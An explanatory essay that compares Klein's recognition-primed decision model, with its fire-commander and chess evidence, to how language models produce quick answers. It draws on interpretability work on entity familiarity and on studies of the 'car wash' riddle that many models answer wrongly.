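# Do Language Models Answer by Recognition? First Responses and Reliability Under Time Pressure

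## Recognition-primed decisions and how a language model answers

The recognition-primed decision model describes how experienced people make decisions when time is short. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it with two colleagues from interviews with fire crew commanders in 1985. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports that most of the time the commanders considered a single course of action, which came to mind as soon as they saw what kind of fire they faced. The researchers had expected them to compare just two options at a time, and had thought even that a radical guess. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) lists later studies that found the same habit among tank platoon leaders, design engineers and officers on naval cruisers.

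A language model is a computer program that continues a text piece by piece. When someone asks it a question, the continuation is an answer. The answer often comes within seconds and shows no sign that the program weighed alternatives, which looks much like what the fire commanders described. The resemblance matters because people now use these programs in fields where experts rely on quick judgement. *Train the Trainers* (2026), a proposal for AI-assisted mental health support among soldiers in the field, names health care and defence as areas where language models are used for decision support.

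In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman, a sceptic of expert intuition, and Klein, one of its defenders, concluded that whether to trust an expert's quick judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and how much chance the expert has had to learn its regularities. The expert's own confidence is a poor guide. Whether any of this applies to a language model depends on whether its quick answers arise in a comparable way, since they might resemble an expert's only in speed.

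### What recognition supplies

In classical decision theory, a person lists the options, scores each on the same criteria, and takes the best. In Klein's model, the decision depends mostly on an earlier step, when the person sizes up the situation and recognizes its type. This rarely means remembering one particular case. The interviewers asked the commanders for such cases and found very few, apparently because memories of similar fires had merged into prototypes over the years. Kahneman and Klein trace the idea back to research on chess masters, who by one estimate recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight, and to Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory.

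In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993) name four things that happen together when an experienced person recognises a situation. Certain cues stand out, so the person knows where to look. They form expectations about what will happen next and see which goals seem reachable. They also think of a typical action, followed by less typical ones. The expectations serve as a check, because a failed one suggests that the person has misread the situation.

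### One fire through the three variants

Klein distinguishes three variants of recognition-primed decisions: making a simple match, diagnosing an unclear situation, and testing an action by mental simulation. A 1981 fire involved elements of all three.

A caller reported a fire in the basement of an apartment building. The captain arrived about five minutes later, saw four storeys of brick with no smoke or flames showing, and went round the side to the basement, where he found flames climbing the clothes chute. He recognised a vertical shaft fire and thought it had only recently started. The cue that now mattered was how far the flames had risen, and he expected his crews to get above them in time. His goal was to put the fire out, and he never considered evacuating the building. His action was to send hoses to the lower floors above the basement and attack from there, which is the usual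 response when a building's construction channels a fire upwards.

This is a simple match, which Klein thinks is probably the most common case. The captain did not see himself as choosing, but Klein still counts it as a decision because reasonable alternatives existed and someone with less experience might have taken one of them.

The captain's assessment was also wrong. The crew with the first hose reported that the fire had already passed their floor. A second crew reported the same from the floor above, and then a third. Walking back to the front, the captain saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. (A shorter account in the same report describes smoke coming out of the eaves instead.) He concluded that the fire must have run up the chute to the top, hit the ceiling and spread along the hall towards the front of the building.

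Here the captain was diagnosing, the variant in which the situation is unclear, either from the start or because something unexpected has happened, and the decision maker builds a story to explain the evidence. If two explanations compete, he or she may build a story for each and judge which is more plausible. Klein's model therefore includes a comparison of explanations, and the action follows from the one the decision maker accepts. In the captain's case all four products of recognition changed together. The goal became search and rescue. The front staircase, which had meant nothing to him a few minutes before, became critical because the residents had to leave by it. He now expected that the fire might outrun the evacuation. The action was to call in more crews and get people out.

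Mental simulation means imagining how an action would unfold in order to accept, adjust or reject it. The clothes-chute fire is only a small example. Someone had to bring water to the front of the building to protect the staircase, but the captain's crews had their hoses at the back. He realised that pulling those hoses, already full of water, round to the front would take longer than waiting for new crews to bring theirs, so he assigned the staircase to the new crews. He could equally have been simply comparing two options for speed, and the record does not show which he did.

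A rescue from the same interviews is a much clearer example. A woman lay semi-conscious and face down across the metal supports of a road sign above a highway, and a lieutenant had to decide how to secure her. He first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front, but when he imagined his crew turning her over, he saw that the move would endanger both her and them. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. He then considered a rescue strap, which had the same faults, and a different way of using the strap, which he could not make simple enough to explain to his crew. Next he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It goes on from behind and has one buckle, so he ordered it brought out. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side.

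The belt was sized for a firefighter in a heavy coat, so the woman slipped through it, but luckily a crew on a ladder below caught her. The lieutenant realised afterwards that an ordinary rope round her wrists would have worked, but that had never come to mind. In a mental simulation, people can only find the problems they think to imagine and test the options that occur to them.

The boundaries between the variants have changed over the years. In the 1993 account, the variants are a simple match, a conscious evaluation of the action, and an evaluation that leads to repairing or rejecting the action. By 1997 Klein had made diagnosis a separate variant.

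### What the short version leaves out

In this model, experts take the first *workable* option, though people often shorten this to going with their first thought. The lieutenant had discarded three options before he reached one that seemed to qualify. Simon called this satisficing, which means stopping at the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Klein (2008) describes the process as a blend of intuition and analysis. In his view, pattern matching alone would be too risky because it sometimes produces flawed options, while full analysis would take so long that the fire would be out of control before it ended.

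The short version also leaves out what happens when expectations fail. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from ShadowBox Training, a company that trains decision makers, divides the model into two loops. In one, the person matches the situation to a pattern and looks for more information if the situation does not develop as the pattern predicts. In the other, the person imagines carrying out the action and changes or replaces it if it would not work.

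The 1988 report gives an example of the first loop. A captain and his crew were spraying the flames in the back of a house, but the water was not having its usual effect. The room was very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed almost at once. The main fire had been in the basement under them. The captain credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues suggest that his cue was the mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

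According to the 1993 account, a commander who has no time to imagine the action carries out the typical one. Time pressure therefore first reduces the checking that catches mistakes. Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that people without enough experience will not think of a good option first, and may be unable to simulate an option properly. They add that recognition can lead to tunnel vision when the task calls for the best answer, or for imagining the worst thing an enemy could do.

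### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a part of one. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the user or operator can change. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. A separate step then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next.

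The two basic ways to pick a token are greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, and sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, the same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. To find a model's default answer, researchers ask it the question many times and see which answer it gives most often.

The greedy answer and the default answer can differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to advise the captain in one phrase, and begins with "Send" with probability 0.6 and "Evacuate" with probability 0.4. After "Send", it is equally likely to go on to hoses for the first, second or third floor, so each of those answers has probability 0.2. After "Evacuate", only "the building" can follow, so that answer has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with "Send" and therefore produces one of the hose answers.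 Sampling a hundred times gives "Evacuate the building" about forty times, more than any other answer. The "first option" of a language model can therefore reasonably mean several things.

In one respect, a language model is easier to study than a fire commander. To establish that someone had made a decision, the interviewers had to work out what else that person could have done, sometimes by asking what a foolish novice might have tried. A researcher with access to a language model's probabilities can see how likely every alternative token was at each step.

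A model can answer directly, so that the first tokens it writes are the answer. *Large Decision Models* (2026) takes this to its limit. The paper describes systems that receive a context $c$, a question $q$ and a finite set of permitted answers $\mathcal{Y}$, and return a probability for each answer after a single pass through the network:

$$p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid c, q, \mathcal{Y}) \in \Delta(\mathcal{Y})$$

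Here $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters and $\Delta(\mathcal{Y})$ for the set of all probability distributions over the permitted answers. The system predicts the answer with the highest probability. The company TypeSafe already offers such a system as a hosted service.

Choosing from a list is quick, but it is a different task from the captain's, because he had no list. Klein and colleagues' coding scheme included a category for choosing among options that someone else supplies, and none of the commanders' decisions fell into it. Similarly, any multiple-choice test of a language model can show how well the model picks from a list, but not whether it would have come up with a good option first without one.

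The alternative to a direct answer is a reasoning trace, also called chain of thought: text that the model writes while working towards an answer. Developers train reasoning models to write a long trace before the final answer. The trace can affect the result because every token in it becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. For a question $q$, the probability of an answer $a$ is then an average over all the traces $r$ that the model might write:

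$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, r)$$

If the last term is about the same whatever the trace contains, the reasoning makes no difference to the answer. A candidate answer is any complete answer that appears in the trace, whether or not it becomes the final one, and a trace may contain several. Commitment is the point after which further reasoning no longer changes the model's answer. Each token requires another pass through the network, so a longer trace takes more time. A common way to put a model under time pressure is therefore a token budget, which limits how many tokens it may write before it must answer.

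*Train the Trainers* describes reasoning models as designed to evaluate several candidate responses and combine them into a final output, rather than merely complete patterns. If that is accurate, a reasoning model behaves less like a fire commander than like the textbook decision maker, who compares options before choosing and whom Klein did not find on the fireground. But this describes what the models are designed to do, and whether they work that way has to be checked in their reasoning traces.

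Traces are also imperfect evidence, for much the same reason as interviews. Klein and colleagues give three reasons for believing that the commanders rarely compared options: people seem unlikely to manage a formal analysis in under a minute, each commander insisted that they had not contrasted options, and the strategy the commanders described seemed to make more sense. Klein and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who believes in hidden comparisons, but they concede that the commanders might have compared options unconsciously or reported their thinking unreliably. A model's trace may likewise leave out what determined the answer.

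With a language model, though, researchers can look inside. As the network processes a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information from these numbers, such as the answer the model is about to give. In a simple version for a yes-or-no question, the probe computes

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

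where $h$ is the list of activations at some point in the text, and $w$ and $b$ are weights that the researchers fit on examples whose final answers they already know. If the probe predicts the final answer on new questions long before the trace states it, information about that answer was present early. This does not prove that the model was using the information. To establish that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

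### Five claims to test

Klein's model yields five claims to check against language models, though his own account gives some reason to expect a poor fit. Klein and colleagues found that people turn to analysis when the data are abstract and alphanumeric and when a problem involves many combinations. Many of the problems researchers give language models, especially in mathematics and programming, are of that kind.

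1. Familiarity triggers the answer. For a commander, recognising the type of fire brings the action with it. If a language model works similarly, a question that looks familiar should draw the familiar answer, even after someone has changed a detail that makes the answer wrong.
2. One option dominates. The commanders usually had a single action in mind. The counterpart would be a default answer that turns up in most runs, with the alternatives far behind.
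3. The first option beats later ones. Klein claims only that an experienced person's first option is usually workable. The stronger claim, that it also tends to be better than the options that come after it, needs separate evidence for people and for models.
4. A test follows. A commander with time to spare imagines the action and repairs or drops it if it would fail. In a language model, something comparable would have to happen before commitment, and it would have to change bad answers more often than good ones.
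5. Performance survives time pressure. Recognition is fast, so an expert should lose little by having to hurry. A language model that relies on recognition should likewise lose little accuracy under a tight token budget, at least on problems of a familiar kind.

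## How good experts' first options are

The fireground interviews recorded how commanders decided but did not measure how good their decisions were. To test whether experts' first ideas are usually good, researchers have used tasks whose answers can be scored, especially chess.

### The fireground figures

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first told the whole story, and the interviewers then went back over it along a timeline. They identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently, and asked how the officer had arrived at each action.

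At 127 of these points (81%), the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the action that went with it. In three of those cases the officer recalled a particular event. One saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another that had fallen off a roof, and ordered the crowd back. The commanders compared options at 18 points, just under 12%. At the remaining 11 they had to invent a course of action because the situation was new to them.

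Much of the comparing came from a single incident, a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local crews had dealt with. They recognised a familiar situation at only 10 of its 22 decision points. Without that fire, the share of recognised situations rises to 87% and the share of comparisons falls to 7%. The crews' inexperience may explain only part of the difference, because they also made many of their decisions in group consultations, where people tend to compare options.

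Commanders made about four in five of all the decisions in under a minute. That was sometimes enough time to compare options. Outside the pumping station they compared options ten times, and in five of those cases they finished within a minute by looking at only one or a few considerations, such as how long each option would take and how risky it was.

The study has several weaknesses. All the evidence came from memory, and 11 of the 32 incidents were more than three years old. The researchers often had to infer the alternatives. The timings were also rough. For example, if an officer answered "immediately", the researchers recorded less than a minute. They did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way, although Klein and colleagues later cited a 1987 test of their coding methods in which coders agreed 87% to 94% of the time. The interview method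 does strengthen the result, because the interviewers looked first for signs that the commander had weighed up options and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none.

The 80% figure is also higher than later studies suggest. Klein wrote in 1993 that it included trivial decisions, although the original report describes the decision points as non-trivial. In a second fireground study, which covered only non-routine command decisions, experts relied on recognition 58% of the time and novices 46%. The figure was 60% for experienced design engineers, who were under no time pressure, and 42% for tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training. These percentages may be somewhat low, because the researchers classed a decision as analytical if they saw any sign that the person had compared two options, even briefly.

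Novices also acted on recognition 46% of the time, so deciding this way does not by itself show that a person's first options are good. Klein and colleagues did not claim that their 1988 data showed this. They stated that they were studying how decisions were made, not whether they were correct, and they came across errors of judgement.

### First moves in chess

Chess suits this question because grandmasters and computer programs can rate every legal move in a position. In 1995 Klein, Wolf, Militello and Zsambok showed 16 skilled players four difficult positions and asked them to think aloud while they looked for a good move. The researchers noted the first move each player mentioned, even if the player later chose a different one.

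The positions came from games that panels of grandmasters had analysed, awarding points to every move they considered playable. Klein reports that only 20 of the 124 legal moves (about one in six) had earned points, but the players chose one of these as their first move 41 times out of 64 (nearly two in three). Picking legal moves at random would have produced a playable first move about ten times.

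This is good support for the claim that a skilled person's first option is usually workable. But it is easy to do better than random choice, because most legal moves in a chess position are poor and a decent player never thinks of them. More than a third of the first moves (23 of 64) also earned no points. And comparing first moves with all legal moves doesn't show whether a player's first idea was better than their second or third.

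### Why the order of ideas matters

In 2003 Johnson and Raab proposed the take-the-first heuristic, which is to choose the first option one generates. It depends on that option being good. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), Medvegy, Raab and colleagues divide the heuristic into rules for searching, stopping and deciding. The person searches for the option that best fits the situation, so better options come to mind earlier. They stop after three or four options and pick the first. In Johnson and Raab's research, experts picked their first option more than 60% of the time.

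A simple case shows why the rule needs options to arrive in order of quality. Suppose someone thinks of two options, and the better one comes to mind first with probability $p$. Taking the first option is then right with probability $p$. Now suppose the person compares the two instead, and identifies the better one with probability $c$, whichever came first. Taking the first option gives better results on average only if

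$$p > c$$

If ideas arrive in random order, $p$ is 0.5, and any comparison more reliable than a coin toss beats taking the first option. If the better idea comes first 80% of the time, a comparison has to be more than 80% accurate to be worth making, even before counting the time it takes. Hurrying makes comparisons less accurate, so it favours taking the first option, provided it does not also make the better idea less likely to come first.

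Medvegy and colleagues tested the order directly with 34 chess players, whom they grouped by Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four. Ten "advanced" players had ratings below 2,000, fourteen "experts" had ratings from 2,000 to 2,399, and ten "masters" had ratings above 2,399. Six of the masters were grandmasters.

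Each player saw four positions. Two called for tactics, where a specific sequence of moves is decisive, and two for longer-term strategy. The player had 15 seconds to write down the best move, then 45 seconds to list other candidates, then four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program, rated the moves from 1 for a blunder to 5 for the best move.

The masters' first moves were significantly better than their second and third, so the condition behind take-the-first seemed to hold for them. The other two groups showed no such order, although many of their members had listed too few moves for a firm conclusion.

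*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment online with 92 weaker players, using the same positions and time limits. The first moves received slightly higher ratings than the later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.159$, where $p$ is now the usual measure of how easily chance could produce such a result). Players kept their first move as their final choice in only 37.3% of cases, compared with 60% among Johnson and Raab's experts.

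Raab and colleagues conclude that take-the-first becomes reliable only at higher levels of skill. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The replication included no group comparable to the masters, so the contrast depends on ten masters and four positions in the earlier study. The non-significant result among weaker players also does not rule out a small advantage that the test could not detect. Some participants said afterwards that they had too little time to work out and enter their moves, which may have obscured any order in their ideas.

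Neither study supported the prediction that stronger players would need fewer options. In the original study, masters listed 3.6 moves on average and advanced players 2.8, a difference that was not significant. In the replication, players with higher ratings in fast online games listed significantly more moves in all four positions. Strong players' good first moves do not seem to come from thinking of only a few moves.

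### Fast play and slow thought

Chess can also be used to test the expectation that experts lose little by hurrying. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) cites two studies as evidence that strict time limits do not harm strong players much. One is a 1988 study of speed chess by Calderwood, Klein and Crandall. The other, *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996), reports that a top grandmaster's rated skill was only slightly lower when he played about six grandmaster-level opponents at once than in ordinary tournament games, where he had much more time for each move. At that level, however, even a slight drop can move a player down many places in the world ranking.

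Tournament records also support this. In blitz chess, each player has five minutes for the whole game, or about four seconds a move. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, found that blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, so the best players at slow chess are mostly also the best at fast chess.

If every player became much worse in blitz by a similar amount, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same, so the correlation doesn't show that players choose equally good moves at both speeds. Fast play also may not be pure recognition. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) argues that players do look ahead in speed chess, and that stronger players do so more accurately.

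Another analysis measured the difficulty of a chess position by the share of available moves that would be blunders. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, this share mattered far more to the error rate than the player's skill. With five possible moves, one additional blunder among them had about the same effect as 600 rating points. Time made essentially no difference unless the player had less than ten seconds for a move. But players decide how long to think and tend to spend more time where it helps most, so game records may understate the benefit of extra time.

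Experiments that test the same player with both short and long thinking times avoid this problem, and they show gains from extra time. In Medvegy and colleagues' study, the average move rating rose from 3.05 for the 15-second moves to 3.36 for the final choices. The improvement came mainly from the tactical positions, where one miscalculation can lose the game. Medvegy and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Moxley and colleagues in which extra thought helped both tournament players and a stronger group with an average rating of 2,194.

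Only the masters made final choices that were no better than their quick ones. Medvegy and colleagues take this as support for trusting the intuition of the very best players. But the difference between groups in how much extra time helped was just short of significant ($p = 0.07$), and ten people are too few to rule out a modest gain.

In the replication, the average rating rose from 2.32 under time pressure to 2.93 without it. Raab and colleagues still conclude that quick choices were not worse than considered ones, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. They also report that the gap between fast and slow moves was smaller for stronger players. This fits the earlier pattern and suggests that extra time helps stronger players less, but it does not show whether the benefit disappears at some level of skill.

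Strong players still need to calculate. Gobet asked 48 Swiss players to think aloud about one position for up to 30 minutes. The masters considered an average of 3.2 possible moves, while players two grades below them considered 6.5. The masters looked an average of 5.0 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one side), compared with 2.9 for the weakest group. They formed their first impression of the position in about a minute, while the weakest group took about four. Recognition seems to have given the masters a shorter list of candidates, which they then examined in more depth.

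How much experts calculate also depends on the task. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) reviews research in which strong players relied mostly on recognition when positions were simple or time was short. When positions were very complex and there was plenty of time, they searched extensively, and some measures of search were ten times higher than in earlier studies. This partly explains why the evidence on time pressure looks inconsistent, since experts will tend to use extra time heavily in studies of hard positions but hardly need it in studies of simple ones.

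### When a familiar solution blocks a better one

More time does not help if the person spends it on the wrong option. In what psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect, a familiar solution stops someone from finding a better one. Bilalić and colleagues, among others, have studied it in chess players.

Players' eye movements suggest how this happens. In one experiment, experts and novices solved problems that contained a familiar move and, in a different part of the board, a better one. When the familiar move was good but not the best, the experts and novices who chose it kept looking at it throughout. The experts who found the best move gradually turned their attention away from the familiar one. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

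So the first idea is hardest to get past when it is good enough, because someone who is satisficing may stop there. If the first idea holds their attention, they may never compare the second one fairly, or even think of it. This complicates the simple case of the two options, which assumed that a person compares them equally well whichever came first.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman and Klein would trust an expert's quick judgement only if the environment has regular cues and the expert has had a proper chance to learn them. Learning them takes long practice with quick, clear feedback.

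Both conditions are necessary. Kahneman and Klein regard medicine and firefighting as fairly regular environments, so practice there can produce real skill. They don't see that regularity in the prices of individual shares or in political events far in the future. Someone can practise forecasting these for decades and become very confident without getting better, because there is little to learn from the cues.

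Chess meets the first condition unusually well. The rules never change, both players can see the whole position, and opponents often punish a bad move within a few turns. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, even for players who have spent most of their lives on the game. Chassy and Gobet describe a study in which Bilalić and colleagues gave players positions from openings they specialised in and openings they did not play. The players performed about 200 rating points worse on the unfamiliar positions, so a grandmaster played only at the level of a master.

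The same can happen to a fire commander. The officers at the oil pumping station knew how to fight fires, but they had never practised on one of that size and kind. They discussed many of their decisions for hours and eventually brought in consultants.

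## How models respond to familiar-looking questions

If familiarity triggers a language model's answer, the model should have an internal signal that distinguishes familiar material from unfamiliar. Researchers have found such a signal, at least for names. Much of the evidence on whole questions comes from a car wash riddle that spread on social media in February 2026.

### Known and unknown names

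Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal that separates known names from unknown ones in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They searched these for features that respond to one group of names but not the other.

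"Do I Know This Entity?" found some features inside language models that are active on familiar names and others that are active on unfamiliar ones. The features that best separated the two were in the middle layers. One was active on the film title "12 Angry Men", for example, and another on the invented title "20 Angry Men". The same two features also separated familiar from unfamiliar players, cities and songs.

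The features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smallest model refused almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one case led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models they tried.

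Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, seems to refuse by default. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active in any conversation, and features for known names suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model therefore answers "basketball". When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppresses the refusal and the model declines to answer. Strengthening the known-name features makes the model name a sport for Batkin, apparently at random.

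The known-name features can also wrongly suppress a refusal without any tampering. When a user asks for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model names a famous paper that he did not write. The features are weakly active in this case, probably because the name is familiar, and weakening them enough makes the model refuse. These experiments needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

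Familiarity therefore seems to influence whether a model answers, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked the four Polish models of the Bielik family about famous, obscure and invented people and places. Activations at the end of the question separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet that model described none of 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest model described only 19. With more lenient grading, the figures were 6 and 33. Two thirds of the athletes in the study were obscure or invented, but the models refused only twice in 2,520 answers.

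A model can have an internal signal of how familiar a name is and still rarely act on it. In a follow-up with twelve models, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found only one, Gemma-4-12B, that refused without any intervention. Shifting its activations along a single familiarity direction raised its refusal rate on famous names from 24% to 100%, and shifting them the opposite way lowered its refusal rate on unknown names from 73% to zero. In two other models, the signal helped predict errors even after Brzezinka controlled for each name's popularity.

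All this concerns names, but Klein's commanders recognised kinds of situation. The closest counterpart in a language model is a kind of question that suggests its own answer.

### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

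Within days the company Opper had tried the question on 53 models. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 42 of them recommended walking on a single try. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. Answers that recommended walking usually gave the reason that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer mentioned that the user might need to drive the car in for an automatic wash, but still recommended walking.

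Some of the right answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. In ten more runs, it gave much the same argument but recommended walking each time.

### Distance against the requirement

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly models lean towards each answer. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose probabilities are therefore open to inspection. After the question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

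$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score favours walking. The models wrote no reasoning, so the score describes their immediate answer.

At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, meaning walking was about nine times as likely as driving, to 13.8, or about a million times as likely. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in every wording, with an average score of −2.4. The other six did little better on two similar questions, about filling up at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across all three questions, those six models were right on 9 of 108 prompts.

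Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model fully took in that the car must be there, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance. If the requirement were only one consideration among others, the car wash score would follow the coffee shop score at a lower level:

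$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $\delta$, a negative number, is the effect of the requirement. The results look much more like this second pattern. In every model, the car wash score fell as the distance grew, and the average $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1.

| Model | Score for coffee shop at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which the model favours driving to the car wash |
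|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

At 10 metres, replacing the coffee shop with the car wash lowered the score of Qwen3.5-27B by 3.7 and that of GPT-OSS-120B by 3.0, so the requirement had at least as much effect on Qwen3.5-27B, which got the answer wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was right because it had hardly any preference for walking in the first place. But in Opper's test, where models had to give a reason along with their choice, it was right only once in ten tries.

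The fact that the car wash score depends on distance at all matters more than how closely the two curves match in shape. Li and colleagues give some weight to that match, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 for the car wash, but any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly.

This only partly fits the recognition account. A short distance prompts the answer "walk", much as a visible cue brings an action to a commander's mind. But the purpose of the trip clearly made a difference too, which it should not have done if the models had simply matched the question to the type "short trip". Judging by the scores, the models seem instead to weigh the cues and usually follow the familiar one.

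### When the model has time to reason

A model allowed to write a reasoning trace before answering could still catch the mistake. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B the question 210 times, with thinking mode on and off and under five sets of instructions. The model recommended walking in 194 runs, recommended driving in 10, and made no recommendation in 6, so 95% of its recommendations were wrong. Under greedy decoding, it recommended walking every time.

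Thinking helped a little. The model recommended driving to the car wash in nine of 100 sampled runs with thinking, compared with one of 100 without it. In one of the failed traces, the model spent most of its reasoning on familiar considerations such as walking speed, the weather and effort. It mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, but never settled where the car was.

Jo nearly concluded that thinking prevented many of the mistakes. In the first full set of runs, each answer had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the rate of wrong recommendations with thinking was between 45% and 95%, depending on the instructions. But 35 of the thinking runs did not count as wrong because they contained no recommendation, and 31 of those had run out of tokens in the middle of the trace. When Jo repeated the thinking runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the rates rose to between 85% and 100%.

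Jo also tried to predict the model's answer from its activations, using a second language model trained to answer questions about them. Just before the recommendation appeared, the second model answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated texts. It also answered "walk" in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving. This would be consistent with "walk" being a default answer that longer reasoning occasionally changes, but six runs is a very small sample. The results also depended on how Jo worded the question. Even when the word "walk" was already in the text, the second model identified the answer in only 2 of 16 runs when the question was open, and in 11 when it named both options.

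### One template, opposite results

Jo's first study, in February, had been more encouraging. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions, 20 runs each. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving, which was the correct answer. When Jo asked it to answer under the headings Situation, Task, Action and Result, a template known as STAR that people use to prepare for job interviews, it recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs. When Jo instead told it that the user was at home with the car parked in the driveway, it recommended driving in only 6.

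Jo credits the Task heading, which makes the model write down the goal before it chooses an action. The Task line was mainly about the car in all 17 correct runs and about the person in the three failures. This fits Jo's explanation, but the wording of that line could also reflect an answer the model was already heading towards.

The same template did not help Qwen3-8B, which recommended walking in all 40 sampled runs with the template and in 34 of 40 with no instructions. Jo suspects that the Action heading forced an early choice. If so, different headings in the same template helped one model and harmed the other, and nobody could have predicted which heading would matter more.

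The surrounding instructions may matter too. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 100 of 100 runs with a ten-line prompt containing the template. When Jo placed the template inside an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

The longer prompt included an instruction to lead with specifics, and Jo argues that this made the model state a conclusion before reasoning. For example, in one answer from a separate trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four headings, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. But the two prompts differed in many other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of putting the conclusion before the reasoning. Jo also did not run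 Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the template may have contributed little to the 100 correct answers.

### Changing one detail

Models might fail the car wash question for reasons that have little to do with other questions. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 500 everyday prompts, many of which contain a tempting cue and an unstated requirement, and tested 14 models on them. When the requirement applied, the models were right 84% of the time on average. They were right only 61.5% of the time when the requirement was that something had to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the tempting cue became weaker, which matches the effect of distance in the car wash question.

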